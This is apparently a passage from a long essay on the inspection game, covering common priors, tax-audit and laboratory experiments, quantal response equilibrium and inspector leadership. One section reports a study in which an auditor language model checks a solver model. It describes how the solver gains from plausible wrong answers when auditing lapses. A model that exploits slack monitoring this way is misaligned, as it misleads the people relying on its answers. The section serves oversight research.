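| **Inspector visits** | Inspector pays 2 | Factory pays 6 |
| **Inspector stays at home** | Factory pays 1 | Inspector pays 2 |

The inspector expects to gain 0.4 when visiting and 0.85 when staying home. The factory expects to gain 0.2 when complying and 1.2 when violating. The bet does not meet Guarino and Tsakas's strict condition, but adding it to the game does not change either player's best action.

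The inspector and the factory disagree about how visits and violations are related. By the inspector's estimates, the odds of a violation are about eight times as high when there is a visit as when there is none. By the factory's estimates, the odds of a visit are only a sixth as high when it violates as when it complies. These two ratios are equal in any single joint distribution, so even if the four estimates did fit a common prior, a small change to one of them would mean they no longer did. Hellman and Samet show that beliefs rarely fit a common prior in some information structures, including this one, while in others all beliefs fit. For example, if a visit and a violation could never coincide, only three outcomes would remain, and any beliefs about them would fit a common prior.

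The test gives the common prior a clear meaning, which answers Gul's complaint, but it does not show that rational people must have one. A broker could buy the ticket from the factory for 0.12 and sell it to the agency for 0.18, making a sure profit of 0.06. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, start from the idea that rational players as a group should leave no such opportunity open, and derive support for correlated equilibrium, with a weakened common prior as a theorem instead of an axiom. Aumann similarly suggests in a footnote that one could add to the theory of rational choice an axiom that people with the same information never bet against each other. But the agency and the factory each expect to gain from dealing with the broker. Only someone who looks at both of them together can see a loss, so the argument for a common prior needs a principle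 about groups.

### What remains without a common prior

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out what follows from common knowledge of rationality alone. An action is rationalisable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do. That belief may allow only actions that are themselves best replies to some belief of the same kind, and so on indefinitely.

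Every action in the basic inspection game is rationalizable. The inspector can rationally visit if he is sure that the factory will violate, and the factory can rationally violate if it is sure that he will stay at home. He can rationally stay at home if he is sure that it will comply, and it can rationally comply if it is sure that he will visit. Each action is therefore rational given a belief about the other player's action, and that action can be justified in the same way.

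Subjective correlated equilibrium, in which the players keep separate priors, is no more restrictive. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel showed in 1987 that a version of it, with a condition on beliefs after every signal, is equivalent to rationalisability. Aumann himself gives a striking example of how little it excludes. In this zero-sum game, the numbers are the row player's gains and the column player's losses:

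| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top guarantees the row player at least 1, and Left ensures that the column player loses no more than 1. These are the only optimal strategies, and with a common prior the players must use them. But suppose that both avoid them. The row player always assigns probability 2/3 to an outcome worth 9 to the row player, while the column player always assigns probability 2/3 to one worth −9 to the row player. Each then expects to gain 3, although the game is zero-sum. Each is acting rationally, since switching to the safe strategy would bring only 2.

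Aumann takes this as a reason to keep the common prior, because beliefs of this kind hide the conflict that game theory is meant to study. But if people do disagree, a weak prediction may be correct. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also rejects the claim that "anything can happen" without a common prior. If a factory were better off violating even when penalized, it would rationally violate regardless of its beliefs, and the inspector would visit if they knew this. The basic game allows so many outcomes because neither side has an action that is always best.

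### Is common knowledge of rationality itself coherent?

Sugden goes further than Bernheim and Pearce. They let each player hold any belief that a chain of reasons supports, but he asks how the player could come to hold one belief instead of another. A forecaster who estimates the chance of rain in Norwich ten days ahead can explain her figure using climate records, air pressures and a theory of the weather, even if others disagree with it. An inspector who knows only that the factory is rational must first predict what it expects of him, which depends on what it thinks he expects, and this regress never reaches any evidence. The assumption of common knowledge of rationality therefore requires players to have probabilities but leaves them no way to form any. Sugden concludes that this assumption is incoherent in games like Matching Pennies, and Ken Binmore makes essentially the same argument.

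For the basic inspection game, "incoherent" is too strong. The assumption does not contradict itself, because the beliefs behind the last bet are consistent and both sides are rational at every state. Sugden has shown that the players' beliefs have no basis in the theory. Someone who treats probabilities as purely personal can reply that the beliefs never needed such a basis. Sugden answers that the forecaster's beliefs are personal too, but she reached them by recognisable methods.

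A real contradiction arises if visits are free and the players are cautious, meaning that they give some probability to every action they cannot rule out. Suppose the inspector cannot rule out a violation. He must visit, because a visit costs nothing and a missed violation costs 10. The factory can work this out and will comply, so the inspector can rule out a violation after all. Now suppose he can rule it out. He then loses nothing by staying at home, so the factory cannot rule that out. It may think a visit unlikely, in which case violating is rational, and the inspector therefore cannot rule out a violation.

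Robin Cubitt and Sugden studied problems of this kind in a 1994 paper and returned to them in *Common Reasoning in Games* (2011), published in *Economics and Philosophy* in 2014. The later paper traces the paradoxes to how theorists combine common knowledge with cautious maximising. Cubitt and Sugden replace common knowledge with what the players can derive by reasoning that they share, an idea they take from the philosopher David Lewis. If shared reasoning proves neither that a violation is rational nor that it is irrational, the question can stay open. Their models are consistent with many standards of rational choice, so the later work repairs what Sugden first criticised as much as it attacks it.

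Games with several moves raise a related problem. In Sugden's example, player A can stop, leaving both players with 0, or pay 1 so that B receives 10. B can then stop, or pay 1 so that A receives 10. A has a last chance to do the same for B. A rational A would stop at that last chance, so B would stop before it, and A should therefore stop at the start. But to know that stopping is best, A must know what B would do if A continued. B would then face a move that common knowledge of rationality had ruled out, and the theory has no account of how B should explain it. Sugden concludes that common knowledge of rationality is not part of what it means to be rational. He compares it to an equilibrium condition in a model where nobody has proved that an equilibrium always exists.

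### How could each side know the other's conjecture?

Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player theorem requires neither a common prior nor a separate assumption of common knowledge of rationality, so this part of the critique does not apply to it. The critique does weaken the 1987 theorem's prediction of how often inspections and violations will occur. A version of Sugden's question about the basis of beliefs still applies to the two-player theorem, because it assumes that each side knows what the other expects.

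Experience is the most natural source of such knowledge. An agency that publishes its visit records can guess what factories expect, and a factory can read the agency's compliance figures. Hellman shows that additional information can never move players further from a common prior. But shared evidence does not always produce agreement. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) shows that two people with different priors may never agree, even after seeing the same endless sequence of signals, if they are uncertain how to interpret them. A manager who sees an official car at the gate may count it as an inspection, while the agency counts it as a delivery of forms. Both could watch the gate for years and still disagree about the visit rate. The theorem, however, requires only that the agency know the manager's estimate, even if it disagrees with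 it.

A convention could also supply the conjectures. If everyone in a trade says that inspectors come about one day in five, a new manager will expect 0.2, and the inspector will know it. Hédoin suggests that common knowledge of belonging to the same community may be enough for a common prior, though he admits that this does not explain why membership should produce such exact agreement. The explanation is more plausible where factory managers are former inspectors than where the two sides rarely meet. Such a convention is also fragile, because an inspector who expects violations one time in ten loses nothing by visiting more or less often than is customary. A driver, by contrast, has a strong reason to keep to the usual side of the road.

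Public announcement is the most direct way to create common knowledge. On Lewis's account, as Sugden describes it, a fact becomes common knowledge through a public state of affairs that everyone has reason to believe holds. That state of affairs must indicate both the fact and that everyone else has reason to believe the state of affairs holds. A notice from the agency can do this if it states both conjectures, for example that inspectors will visit on 20 per cent of occasions and that the agency expects violations on 10 per cent.

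The factory manager still has to believe the notice. A manager who reads it but keeps expecting a visit only one time in ten can hold that estimate only until learning that the agency knows it and will therefore visit.

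## What happens when the two sides' expectations do not match?

A manager who expects too few visits may know what a visit costs the agency but predict its choices badly, or may overestimate that cost. Aumann's common prior covers both kinds of belief, because his states of the world include the players' actions as well as their payoffs. In a three-part article of 1967–68, John Harsanyi extended game theory to players who do not know each other's payoffs, using a prior about payoffs alone. He gave each player a "type", which fixes that player's payoffs. Chance draws the types from the prior, which everyone knows, and each player learns only their own type. An equilibrium then specifies what every type does.

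A prior about payoffs concerns facts that someone could in principle check, such as how much each factory saves by dumping its waste. The two sides can expect different visit rates even when both know all the payoffs, as in the basic game. Disagreements about payoffs are easier to analyze than disagreements about visit rates, because we can work out what each side will wrongly expect of the other.

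### Two types of firm

Suppose that most firms gain 2 from an undetected violation, as before, but some gain 12 because their waste is expensive to treat. The penalty is 8 for both types. A firm that gains 2 is still indifferent between violating and complying when the chance of a visit is 0.2, but a firm that gains 12 is indifferent only when the chance is 12/(12 + 8) = 0.6. A visit still costs the inspector 1 and a missed violation 10. Because the inspector cannot tell the types apart, it is indifferent between visiting and not visiting when 10 per cent of all firms violate.

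If fewer than 10 per cent of firms are strongly tempted, the inspector visits with probability 0.2. All the strongly tempted firms violate, since each expects to gain 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 8 = 8. The weakly tempted firms are indifferent, and just enough of them violate to bring the total to 10 per cent.

If more than 10 per cent of firms are strongly tempted, a visit rate of 0.2 no longer works, because those firms alone would push violations above 10 per cent and the inspector would want to visit every time. The visit rate therefore has to rise until some of them hold back, which happens only at 0.6. At that rate, no weakly tempted firm violates.

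| Strongly tempted firms | Chance of a visit | Share of them that violate | Share of the others that violate | Violations overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.2 | 100% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 15% | 0.6 | 67% | 0% | 10% |

The violation rate is the same in both rows, but the second requires three times as many visits. The visit rate triples when the share passes exactly 10 per cent. If an agency puts the share at 9 per cent and firms put it at 11 per cent, their estimates are close, but the firms expect three times the actual visit rate.

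A jump this sharp happens only when there are two distinct types of firm. If firms' gains vary continuously, the tenth of firms with the most to gain violate, and the visit rate has to make the firm at the edge of that group indifferent between violating and complying. With gains spread evenly between 2 and 12, the firm at the edge gains 11 and the visit rate is 11/19, or 0.58. If the agency thinks the gains run only from 2 to 10, it puts the edge at 9.2 and visits with probability 0.53, which is a much smaller error. The two sides therefore need to agree on how tempted the most tempted tenth of firms are, but they can disagree about the average firm without doing any harm.

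### A mistake that the total conceals

Now suppose the inspector believes that 5 per cent of firms are strongly tempted, while the firms believe that 15 per cent are. Each side thinks the other shares its figure. The inspector visits with probability 0.2, but the firms expect a visit with probability 0.6, so the weakly tempted firms comply and two thirds of the strongly tempted firms violate.

If the firms are right, violations run at 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.1. This is exactly the rate that the inspector expected, so one visit in ten finds a violation and the agency has no reason to revise anything. The four possible combinations look like this:

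| Inspector believes | Firms believe | True share | Chance of a visit | Violations | Inspector's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 15% | 15% | 0.2 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 15% | 5% | 0.2 | 3.3% | 0.47 |
| 15% | 5% | 5% | 0.6 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 15% | 5% | 15% | 0.6 | 19.5% | 1.38 |

Whenever the firms are right about themselves, the violation rate is 10 per cent, whatever the inspector believes. The firms are more likely to be right than the inspector, since they know their own waste costs and can guess their competitors'. An agency that judges its inspection rate by the number of violations it finds may therefore miss its mistake. It can learn more from which firms commit the violations. In the first row, the inspector expects half of the violators to be weakly tempted firms, but all of them have expensive waste.

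The firms will probably notice the mismatch first. A firm that expects a visit on 60 per cent of occasions would go five occasions without one only 1 per cent of the time. At the true rate of 20 per cent, this happens about a third of the time. Once the strongly tempted firms have learned the true rate, all of them violate. The violation rate rises to at least 15 per cent and the inspector's average loss to at least 1.4. In 200 visits the inspector would then find about 30 violations instead of the expected 20. The agency's first sign of trouble may be a sudden rise in violations, although neither its visits nor the firms' payoffs have changed.

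### What firms believe about audits

The example assumes that firms have a specific visit rate in mind and act on it. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2019), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested both assumptions with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that pay value added tax. This tax is documented on paper invoices that the authority can check only in an audit, so the risk of an audit should matter to any firm thinking of cheating. The firms also had real money at stake, since they paid an average of $11,800 a year in taxes. They had been registered for about fifteen years on average.

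The authority assigned four kinds of letter at random. The baseline letter contained only routine information. The audit-statistics letter added the probability of an audit in at least one of the next three years and the usual penalty. The third kind explained that evasion makes an audit more likely, and the fourth described the public goods that the missing taxes could buy. The researchers calculated the probabilities in the audit-statistics letters from random samples of fifty similar firms, so firms received different figures by chance, such as 8, 10 or 15 per cent. All were honest estimates, and they averaged 11.7 per cent.

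Firms that received the audit statistics paid about 7.0 per cent more tax in the following year than firms that received the baseline letter. In the second year the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. The letter about evasion and audits raised payments by 7.1 per cent, and the letter about public goods raised them by 5.1 per cent.

Bergolo and colleagues surveyed the firms some months later and found that the letter had lowered the perceived probability of an audit. The firms had apparently been overestimating the risk, and they paid more after learning that it was smaller than they thought. Under the standard economic model of tax evasion, in which a firm weighs the tax it would save against the expected penalty, they would have paid more only if the statistics had made an audit or a heavy penalty seem more likely. The size of the stated probability made no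 measurable difference, and neither did the size of the stated penalty.

Letters to a separate group of firms, which the authority had already selected for possible auditing, announced the firms' true audit probability, either 25 or 50 per cent. Again, their response did not depend on the number. In the inspection game, a firm changes its behaviour only when the probability crosses its own break-even point. The result could therefore fit the game if few firms had a break-even point between 25 and 50 per cent, but that would be quite a coincidence among thousands of different businesses.

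Bergolo and colleagues prefer an explanation based on fear, in which a message about audits frightens the owner, who then neglects the probability. Part of the effect may not come from the mention of audits, because a letter that did not mention them had an effect of 5.1 per cent. But the finding about the stated numbers holds whatever the explanation, and it counts against any equilibrium in which a firm complies when the inspection probability is 0.21 and violates when it is 0.19.

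Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, measured this mismatch in a laboratory experiment with 675 participants in groups of three. One member, the potential taker, could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, paid for a probability of detection between 0.25 and 0.85. The potential taker knew the fine, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but not the probability of detection. Before deciding whether to take the points, each potential taker guessed the probability for every possible fine and could earn 2,000 points for a correct guess.

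When a participant had chosen the fine, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities at higher fines. Potential takers did not anticipate this, and their guesses of the probability hardly changed with the fine on average. About a third expected detection to rise with the fine, another third expected it to fall, and the rest expected no change or showed no pattern. Only 77 of the 225 (34%) guessed the actual probability, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

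Enforcers chose more inspection when the fine was higher, the reverse of the basic game's prediction. But in this game, unlike the basic one, catching a taker earned the enforcer nothing. A selfish enforcer would always have bought the cheapest probability, so those who paid for more presumably cared about the charity or about punishing thieves. The evidence at high fines is also thin, since only 4 of the 151 groups with a deliberately chosen fine used the highest one. The result about beliefs is firmer, because every potential taker made a guess for every fine. People who see the penalty but not the inspection rate apparently do not deduce the rate from the penalty, as both sides must in the basic game's equilibrium.

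### Should the agency keep the rate vague?

If firms overestimate the risk of an audit, an agency might prefer to leave them uninformed. Bergolo and colleagues note that tax authorities seem to prefer concealing their audit probabilities. The theoretical case for concealment relies on ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones.

Suppose a factory with the payoffs of the running example knows only that the chance of a visit is between 0.05 and 0.25, and judges each option by its worst case. At 0.25, violating is worse for the factory than complying, so it complies. The true rate could be 0.15, and a factory that knew this would violate. At that rate, the agency makes a quarter fewer visits than it would need at 0.2.

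The economists Arthur Snow and Ronald Warren pointed out in 2005 that this works only on people who dislike ambiguity. Those who like it respond the opposite way. A factory that judged by the best case would use the 0.05, expect 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.5 and violate. Widening the range strengthens both reactions, so the effect on total compliance depends on how many firms of each kind there are, which an agency may not know.

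Lang and Wambach (2008), in *The fog of fraud*, apply the idea to insurance companies, most of which publish little about how often fraud occurs or how often they detect it. They argue that an insurer may do better by publishing nothing and making no commitment to audit, because uncertainty keeps ambiguity-averse customers honest. A credible announcement of thorough audits might be a powerful deterrent, but it would also remove that uncertainty.

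However, a factory needs a reason to be uncertain about the visit rate. If every factory complied out of caution, an inspector with the payoffs of the running example would stop visiting, and a factory that knew those payoffs could work this out. Real differences between inspectors can sustain the uncertainty. If visits cost some agencies almost nothing and others a lot, a factory that does not know which kind it faces cannot rule out a high visit rate, and the agencies with high costs benefit from the reputation of those with low costs.

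The Uruguayan results do not settle whether vagueness is wise. The letters with statistics removed some of the vagueness and lowered the perceived risk, which in theory should have reduced tax payments, yet payments went up. Any gain from vagueness may also be temporary, since firms can tell each other how often inspectors have come.

### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the payoffs exactly and count people's choices. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the most direct test of Tsebelis's result about fines, with 196 participants. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment, held at the University of Leipzig.

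The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them then became inspectors, while the other half could steal from each other. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check one person and received 10 for catching a thief. The fine was 6 points in half of the thirty rounds and 25 in the other half. The computer formed new groups in every round, so nobody could build a relationship with a particular opponent.

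Inspectors are indifferent when the theft rate equals the cost of a check divided by the reward, 5/10, whatever the fine. Thieves are indifferent when the inspection rate equals the gain divided by the fine, which is 5/6 or 5/25. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the fifteen rounds:

| | Thefts, fine of 6 | Inspections, fine of 6 | Thefts, fine of 25 | Inspections, fine of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
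| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| Observed, low fine first | 54–66% | 48–56% | 33–46% | 31–40% |
| Observed, high fine first | 64–72% | 54–64% | 44–52% | 42–56% |

As Tsebelis argued, the higher fine led to fewer inspections, although the drop was much smaller than predicted. It also reduced theft, which should have stayed the same according to the equilibrium prediction.

The two deviations are connected. With the low fine, inspectors checked too rarely, so stealing gained points on average and people stole more. With the high fine, they checked too often. At an inspection rate of 40 per cent, a theft lost 5 points on average (5 − 0.4 × 25 = −5), yet roughly two people in five still stole. Rauhut also compared the choices with fictitious play, a learning model in which each player responds to how often opponents have taken each action so far, and found that people learn only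 slowly in this game.

Rauhut and Junker then simulated the experiment with artificial players who learn from experience. Without random errors, the simulated rates swung widely from round to round but averaged close to the Nash equilibrium. When errors were added to the players' whole decision, so that chance counted for about as much as payoffs, the simulation resembled the laboratory results. Adding errors only to the players' estimates of each other did not reproduce those results. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime *because* people are imperfectly rational. This slightly overstates the finding, because heavy random error pulls every rate towards 50 per cent, and the observed rates were already fairly close to that.

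### Equilibrium with mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, is a more systematic way to allow for errors. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the most common version, a person who expects to gain Δ points by stealing does so with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ)).

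The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 people choose at random, and as λ grows their choices approach best replies. Everyone also has correct expectations about how often the others will act, mistakes included. For the Leipzig payoffs this gives:

| Precision | Thefts, fine of 6 | Inspections, fine of 6 | Thefts, fine of 25 | Inspections, fine of 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
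| λ = 0.2 | 59% | 54% | 28% | 39% |
| λ = 1 | 61% | 76% | 37% | 22% |
| No mistakes (Nash) | 50% | 83% | 50% | 20% |

Fines now deter theft at any positive and finite precision. A perfectly precise inspector can cut the inspection rate from 83 to 20 per cent while the theft rate stays at 50, because at that theft rate the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. An imprecise inspector inspects less only if inspecting has become less profitable, which requires the theft rate to fall. The row for λ = 0.2 is quite close to the observed inspection rates, but the fall in theft it shows is too large.

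Tsebelis's result therefore holds in the limit where nobody makes mistakes, and even small imprecision restores part of the ordinary effect of a fine. However, quantal response equilibrium does not explain mismatched expectations, because it assumes that people's expectations are right and that they err only in their choices. The theft and inspection rates alone may not show whether people erred in their expectations or their choices, so it is valuable for experiments to ask participants for their beliefs, as Friehe and colleagues did.

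### Fines, bonuses and long relationships

Employers who check on their staff play the same game. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compares fines for people caught breaking a standard with bonuses for people found to be keeping it. The standard prediction for the game in the paper is that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them, whereas neither has any effect in the basic game. This prediction follows if the inspector collects the fine, as in Munich, and pays the bonus. A fine then makes inspecting more attractive, so it takes fewer violations to keep the inspector indifferent, and a bonus has the opposite effect. In the experiment, fines did deter violations, but the prediction about bonuses was less accurate.

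A second experiment, by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, kept the same employer and employee together for at least 70 rounds. It had 178 participants at the University of Nottingham. The employer's payoff stands first:

| | Work | Shirk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Inspect** | 30, 20 | 10, 15 |
| **Do not inspect** | 45, 20 | 5, 35 |

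In the only equilibrium of a single round, the employer inspects with probability 0.75 and the employee shirks with probability 0.75. In some groups, the employer could use up to five tokens to punish or reward the employee at the end of a round. For each token used, the employer lost 1 point and the employee lost or gained 3. A selfish employer would never use a token in a single round, so the predicted inspection and shirking rates were both 75 per cent in every group.

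| What the employer could add | Inspections | Shirking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| Punishment, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Reward, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Punishment at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

Even without tokens, employees shirked much less than predicted. Quantal response equilibrium, in which people make random mistakes but still choose the more profitable action more often, cannot explain this. Employers inspected 70 per cent of the time, so shirking earned employees 21 points on average and working 20, yet employees shirked only 46 per cent of the time. At that rate of shirking, inspecting earned employers 20.8 points on average and not inspecting 26.6. If these averages are calculated by treating the two choices as independent, as they are here, both sides chose the less profitable action more than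 half of the time.

The long relationship is a better explanation. An inspection that loses money in one round may discourage shirking in later rounds, and an employee who works may hope for fewer inspections. Repetition also allows outcomes that are impossible in a single round. When rewards are available at any time, the pair can settle on work, no inspections and the full reward, which gives them 40 and 35 points, compared with 15 and 20 in the one-round equilibrium. Many pairs came close to this. Employers who had not inspected rewarded a working employee 95 per cent of the time, usually with all five tokens. When employers could use both rewards and punishments, they relied mainly on rewards.

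An agency that deals with the same factory for years may therefore get more compliance than the one-round equilibrium suggests. But the free rewards depended on the employer learning at the end of each round whether the employee had worked, even without inspecting. Few agencies have this information. An environmental agency that has not visited a factory usually does not know whether it complied, and so whether to reward it.

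### People who mix for a living

Professional athletes play similar games throughout their careers, whereas laboratory participants have had at most an hour's practice. Rauhut and Junker illustrate the inspection game with two examples from sport. A tennis player wants to serve to the side that the receiver does not expect, and a footballer wants to shoot a penalty where the goalkeeper does not dive. In equilibrium, the server or kicker should succeed equally often on either side.

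Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that top tennis players passed this test, winning points about as often when they served to the left as to the right. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose reached a similar conclusion in 2002 from penalty kicks in the French and Italian leagues. These settings favour the theory because the players have nearly opposite interests, get quick feedback and earn large rewards for skill, conditions that few factory managers or inspectors share.

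The tennis players did make the mistake of switching sides more often than a random sequence would. The same habit would increase an inspector's losses. Suppose the inspector in the running example still visits on one day in five but never on two days in a row. The chance of a visit is then zero on the day after a visit and 0.25 on all other days. A factory that notices will violate on the day after each visit and comply the rest of the time. The violation rate doubles to 20 per cent, the inspector catches none of the violations, and the average loss rises from 1 to 2.2. A die or a random number generator avoids this problem, as long as the inspector does not overrule it because two visits in a row look odd.

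### When AI models learn the game

Machine learning systems can play far more rounds than any athlete. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an inspection game to train two language models together. The solver answers a question, and the auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. Training may have made the solver prone to plausible but wrong answers, which corresponds to the gain from a violation. The auditor is rewarded for catching a wrong answer but penalized for each audit and each false alarm.

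With fixed rewards, the game has one equilibrium, which is mixed. The audit probability is the solver's extra gain from a wrong answer divided by the difference in reward between a good answer and a caught wrong one. If there is no penalty for false alarms, the share of wrong answers is the cost of an audit divided by the reward for a catch. In the running example, the extra gain is 2 and the difference in reward is 10, so the audit probability is 0.2. An audit costs 1 and a catch earns 10, so the share of wrong answers is 0.1.

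Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning will not in general lead two models to this equilibrium. As the solver improves, the auditor no longer gains from auditing and does it less, so the solver can gain from wrong answers again. The artificial thieves and inspectors in Leipzig swung back and forth for the same reason. The proposed remedy is to keep changing the rewards. A controller tries different sets of rewards, measures the resulting behaviour by the standards of the people in charge, and returns more often to the sets that worked. The aim is to keep the pair near a point where the solver behaves well and audits are rare. That point is not an equilibrium under any fixed rewards that let the solver gain from a wrong answer.

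The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small model for programming, in both roles. The solver wrote a program or declined to try. The auditor could then write one test that it expected the program to fail. Training ran for 80 cycles, and the controller chose among eight sets of rewards. The table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program on problems held back from training:

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all samples |
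| --- | --- |
| Before training with the controller | 61.9% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Adding an auditor made almost no difference while the rewards stayed fixed, but with changing rewards the error rate fell by half. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark, the solver trained this way submitted wrong programs 56.75 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent under fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

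Part of this improvement came from declining more often. On LiveCodeBench, the solver with changing rewards was right more often when it attempted a problem, but it solved fewer problems overall than the solver with fixed right-or-wrong rewards. It also scored lower on the measure of overall value that the controller had used in training, because its balance between trying and declining no longer suited the harder problems. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so chance may explain some of the differences, though probably not a gap of thirty percentage points.

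The experiment supports the claim that an auditor's incentives need attention after the solver starts to look reliable, but not the idea that two learning systems will find the mixed equilibrium by themselves. Unlike an agency and a factory, the models also had a controller that monitored both sides' behaviour, checked every program against known tests and could change both sides' payoffs.

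## Can the inspector solve the problem by announcing the inspection rate?

The controller that trained those two language models could change both sides' payoffs. An environmental agency usually can't, but it may be able to change the order of moves by publishing an inspection rate before the factory acts and committing to it. This idea comes from Maschler and is called inspector leadership. Avenhaus and colleagues consider it a natural fit for inspection games. Von Stengel explains that the inspector should lead because a party with a legal duty to comply cannot openly declare that it will break the rule.

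The factory no longer has to guess the chance of a visit. It compares the announced rate with its own break-even point of 0.2:

| Announced rate | Factory's expected payoff from violating | Factory's response | Inspector's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | Violates | 10 |
| 0.10 | 1 | Violates | 9.10 |
| 0.19 | 0.1 | Violates | 8.29 |
| 0.21 | −0.1 | Complies | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | −1 | Complies | 0.30 |
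| 1 | −8 | Complies | 1 |

Announcing an inspection rate just above 0.2 ends the violations and cuts the inspector's loss from 1 to about 0.2. The inspector makes about as many visits as before, so the whole gain comes from preventing the violations it used to miss. The factory still gets 0.

At an inspection rate of exactly 0.2, the factory is indifferent, and the inspector could lose anything from 0.2 to 8.2. Maschler assumed that an indifferent factory would comply, and noted that the inspector could otherwise raise the rate slightly. Von Stengel writes that Rudolf Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir replaced this assumption with an argument in 1991. If the factory violated at 0.2, the inspector would want a slightly higher rate, but halving the increase would always be better still, so no rate would be best. The factory must therefore comply at 0.2 in an equilibrium of the leadership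 game.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) found in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the original game. In the inspection game, announcing the inspection rate gives the inspector about −0.2, whereas even a mediator with a correlating device could give the inspector only −1.

How much the inspector gains from an announcement depends on its payoffs. In the zero-sum version of the game, where bonuses make each catch worth 7, the inspector gets −0.2 with or without an announcement. An inspector who gained more than 39 from each catch would prefer to announce a rate just below 0.2, so that the factory would always violate. This fits Andreozzi's finding that rewarding the police can increase crime.

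Fines also work differently when the inspector commits to a rate first. If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, the inspector can announce a rate just above 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the factory still complies. The inspector can then make fewer visits without violations returning, which is why Hirshleifer and Rasmusen argued that Tsebelis's result fails when the policy-maker moves first.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, report that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle. In their model, the inspector announces a statistical test in advance and may raise false alarms, which hurt both sides. If both sides choose at once, false alarms prevent an outcome in which the inspected party complies with certainty, but announcing the test first restores it. The inspector must still allow for false alarms, because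 they make compliance less attractive. If one visit in ten to a compliant factory produces a false alarm that lowers the factory's payoff by 4, the break-even inspection rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.208.

Von Stengel extends leadership to an inspector with a limited number of visits to spread over many periods. At each stage the inspector commits to the same inspection probability as in the game without leadership. The factory complies as long as the inspector has visits left and starts violating once they run out.

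### A strict reason to randomise

Sugden objected that no belief about the factory could make a mixture better than every definite action. But an inspector who must announce a rule strictly prefers the mixture, because the announced rate influences what the factory does. Visiting with probability 0.21 gives an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 1 for always visiting and 10 for never visiting. Sugden's argument still holds when the two players choose at the same time, so announcing the rate avoids his objection by changing the game.

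The two sides also need to know much less. The factory needs to know only the announced rate and its own payoffs of 2 and −8, not what a visit costs the inspector, what the inspector expects, or whether the inspector is rational. The inspector needs to know the factory's approximate break-even point and that the factory will act on it. The two sides don't need a common prior about actions, and the inspector's estimate of the break-even point no longer has to be exact. If the factory's gain from a violation could be anything between 1.9 and 2.1, a rate of 0.21 would still deter it.

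Once the inspector announces a rate, the firms' own estimates of how many firms are strongly tempted no longer matter, but the inspector may still need one. Strongly tempted firms gain 12 from a violation and have a break-even point of 0.6, so a rate of 0.21 deters only the others, while 0.61 deters everyone. If 5 per cent of firms are strongly tempted, the two rates cost the inspector almost the same, 0.605 and 0.61 per occasion. If 15 per cent are, they cost about 1.40 and 0.61.

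### An announced rate is not an announced visit

The factory in these examples knows how likely a visit is but not when it will come. If the agency instead published which 210 of every 1,000 occasions it would inspect, the factory would violate on the other 790, just as it would after a complete leak, and the agency's average loss would rise from 0.21 to 8.11.

The damage from predictable visits depends on whether the inspected party can time its violations around them. A factory that discharges waste into a river can stop for a day, but a contractor who has put too little gravel under a road cannot add it the night before the auditors arrive. When violations leave lasting traces, an agency loses little even if it announces the visit itself.

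### Why would the agency keep its promise?

Once every factory complies, each visit costs 1 and finds nothing. The inspector, who was indifferent about visiting in the simultaneous game, now strictly prefers not to carry out the announced inspections. If factories foresee this, they will ignore the announcement, and the game will return to its old equilibrium. *Inspector Leadership* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) therefore describes an inspector who announces the strategy both in advance and credibly.

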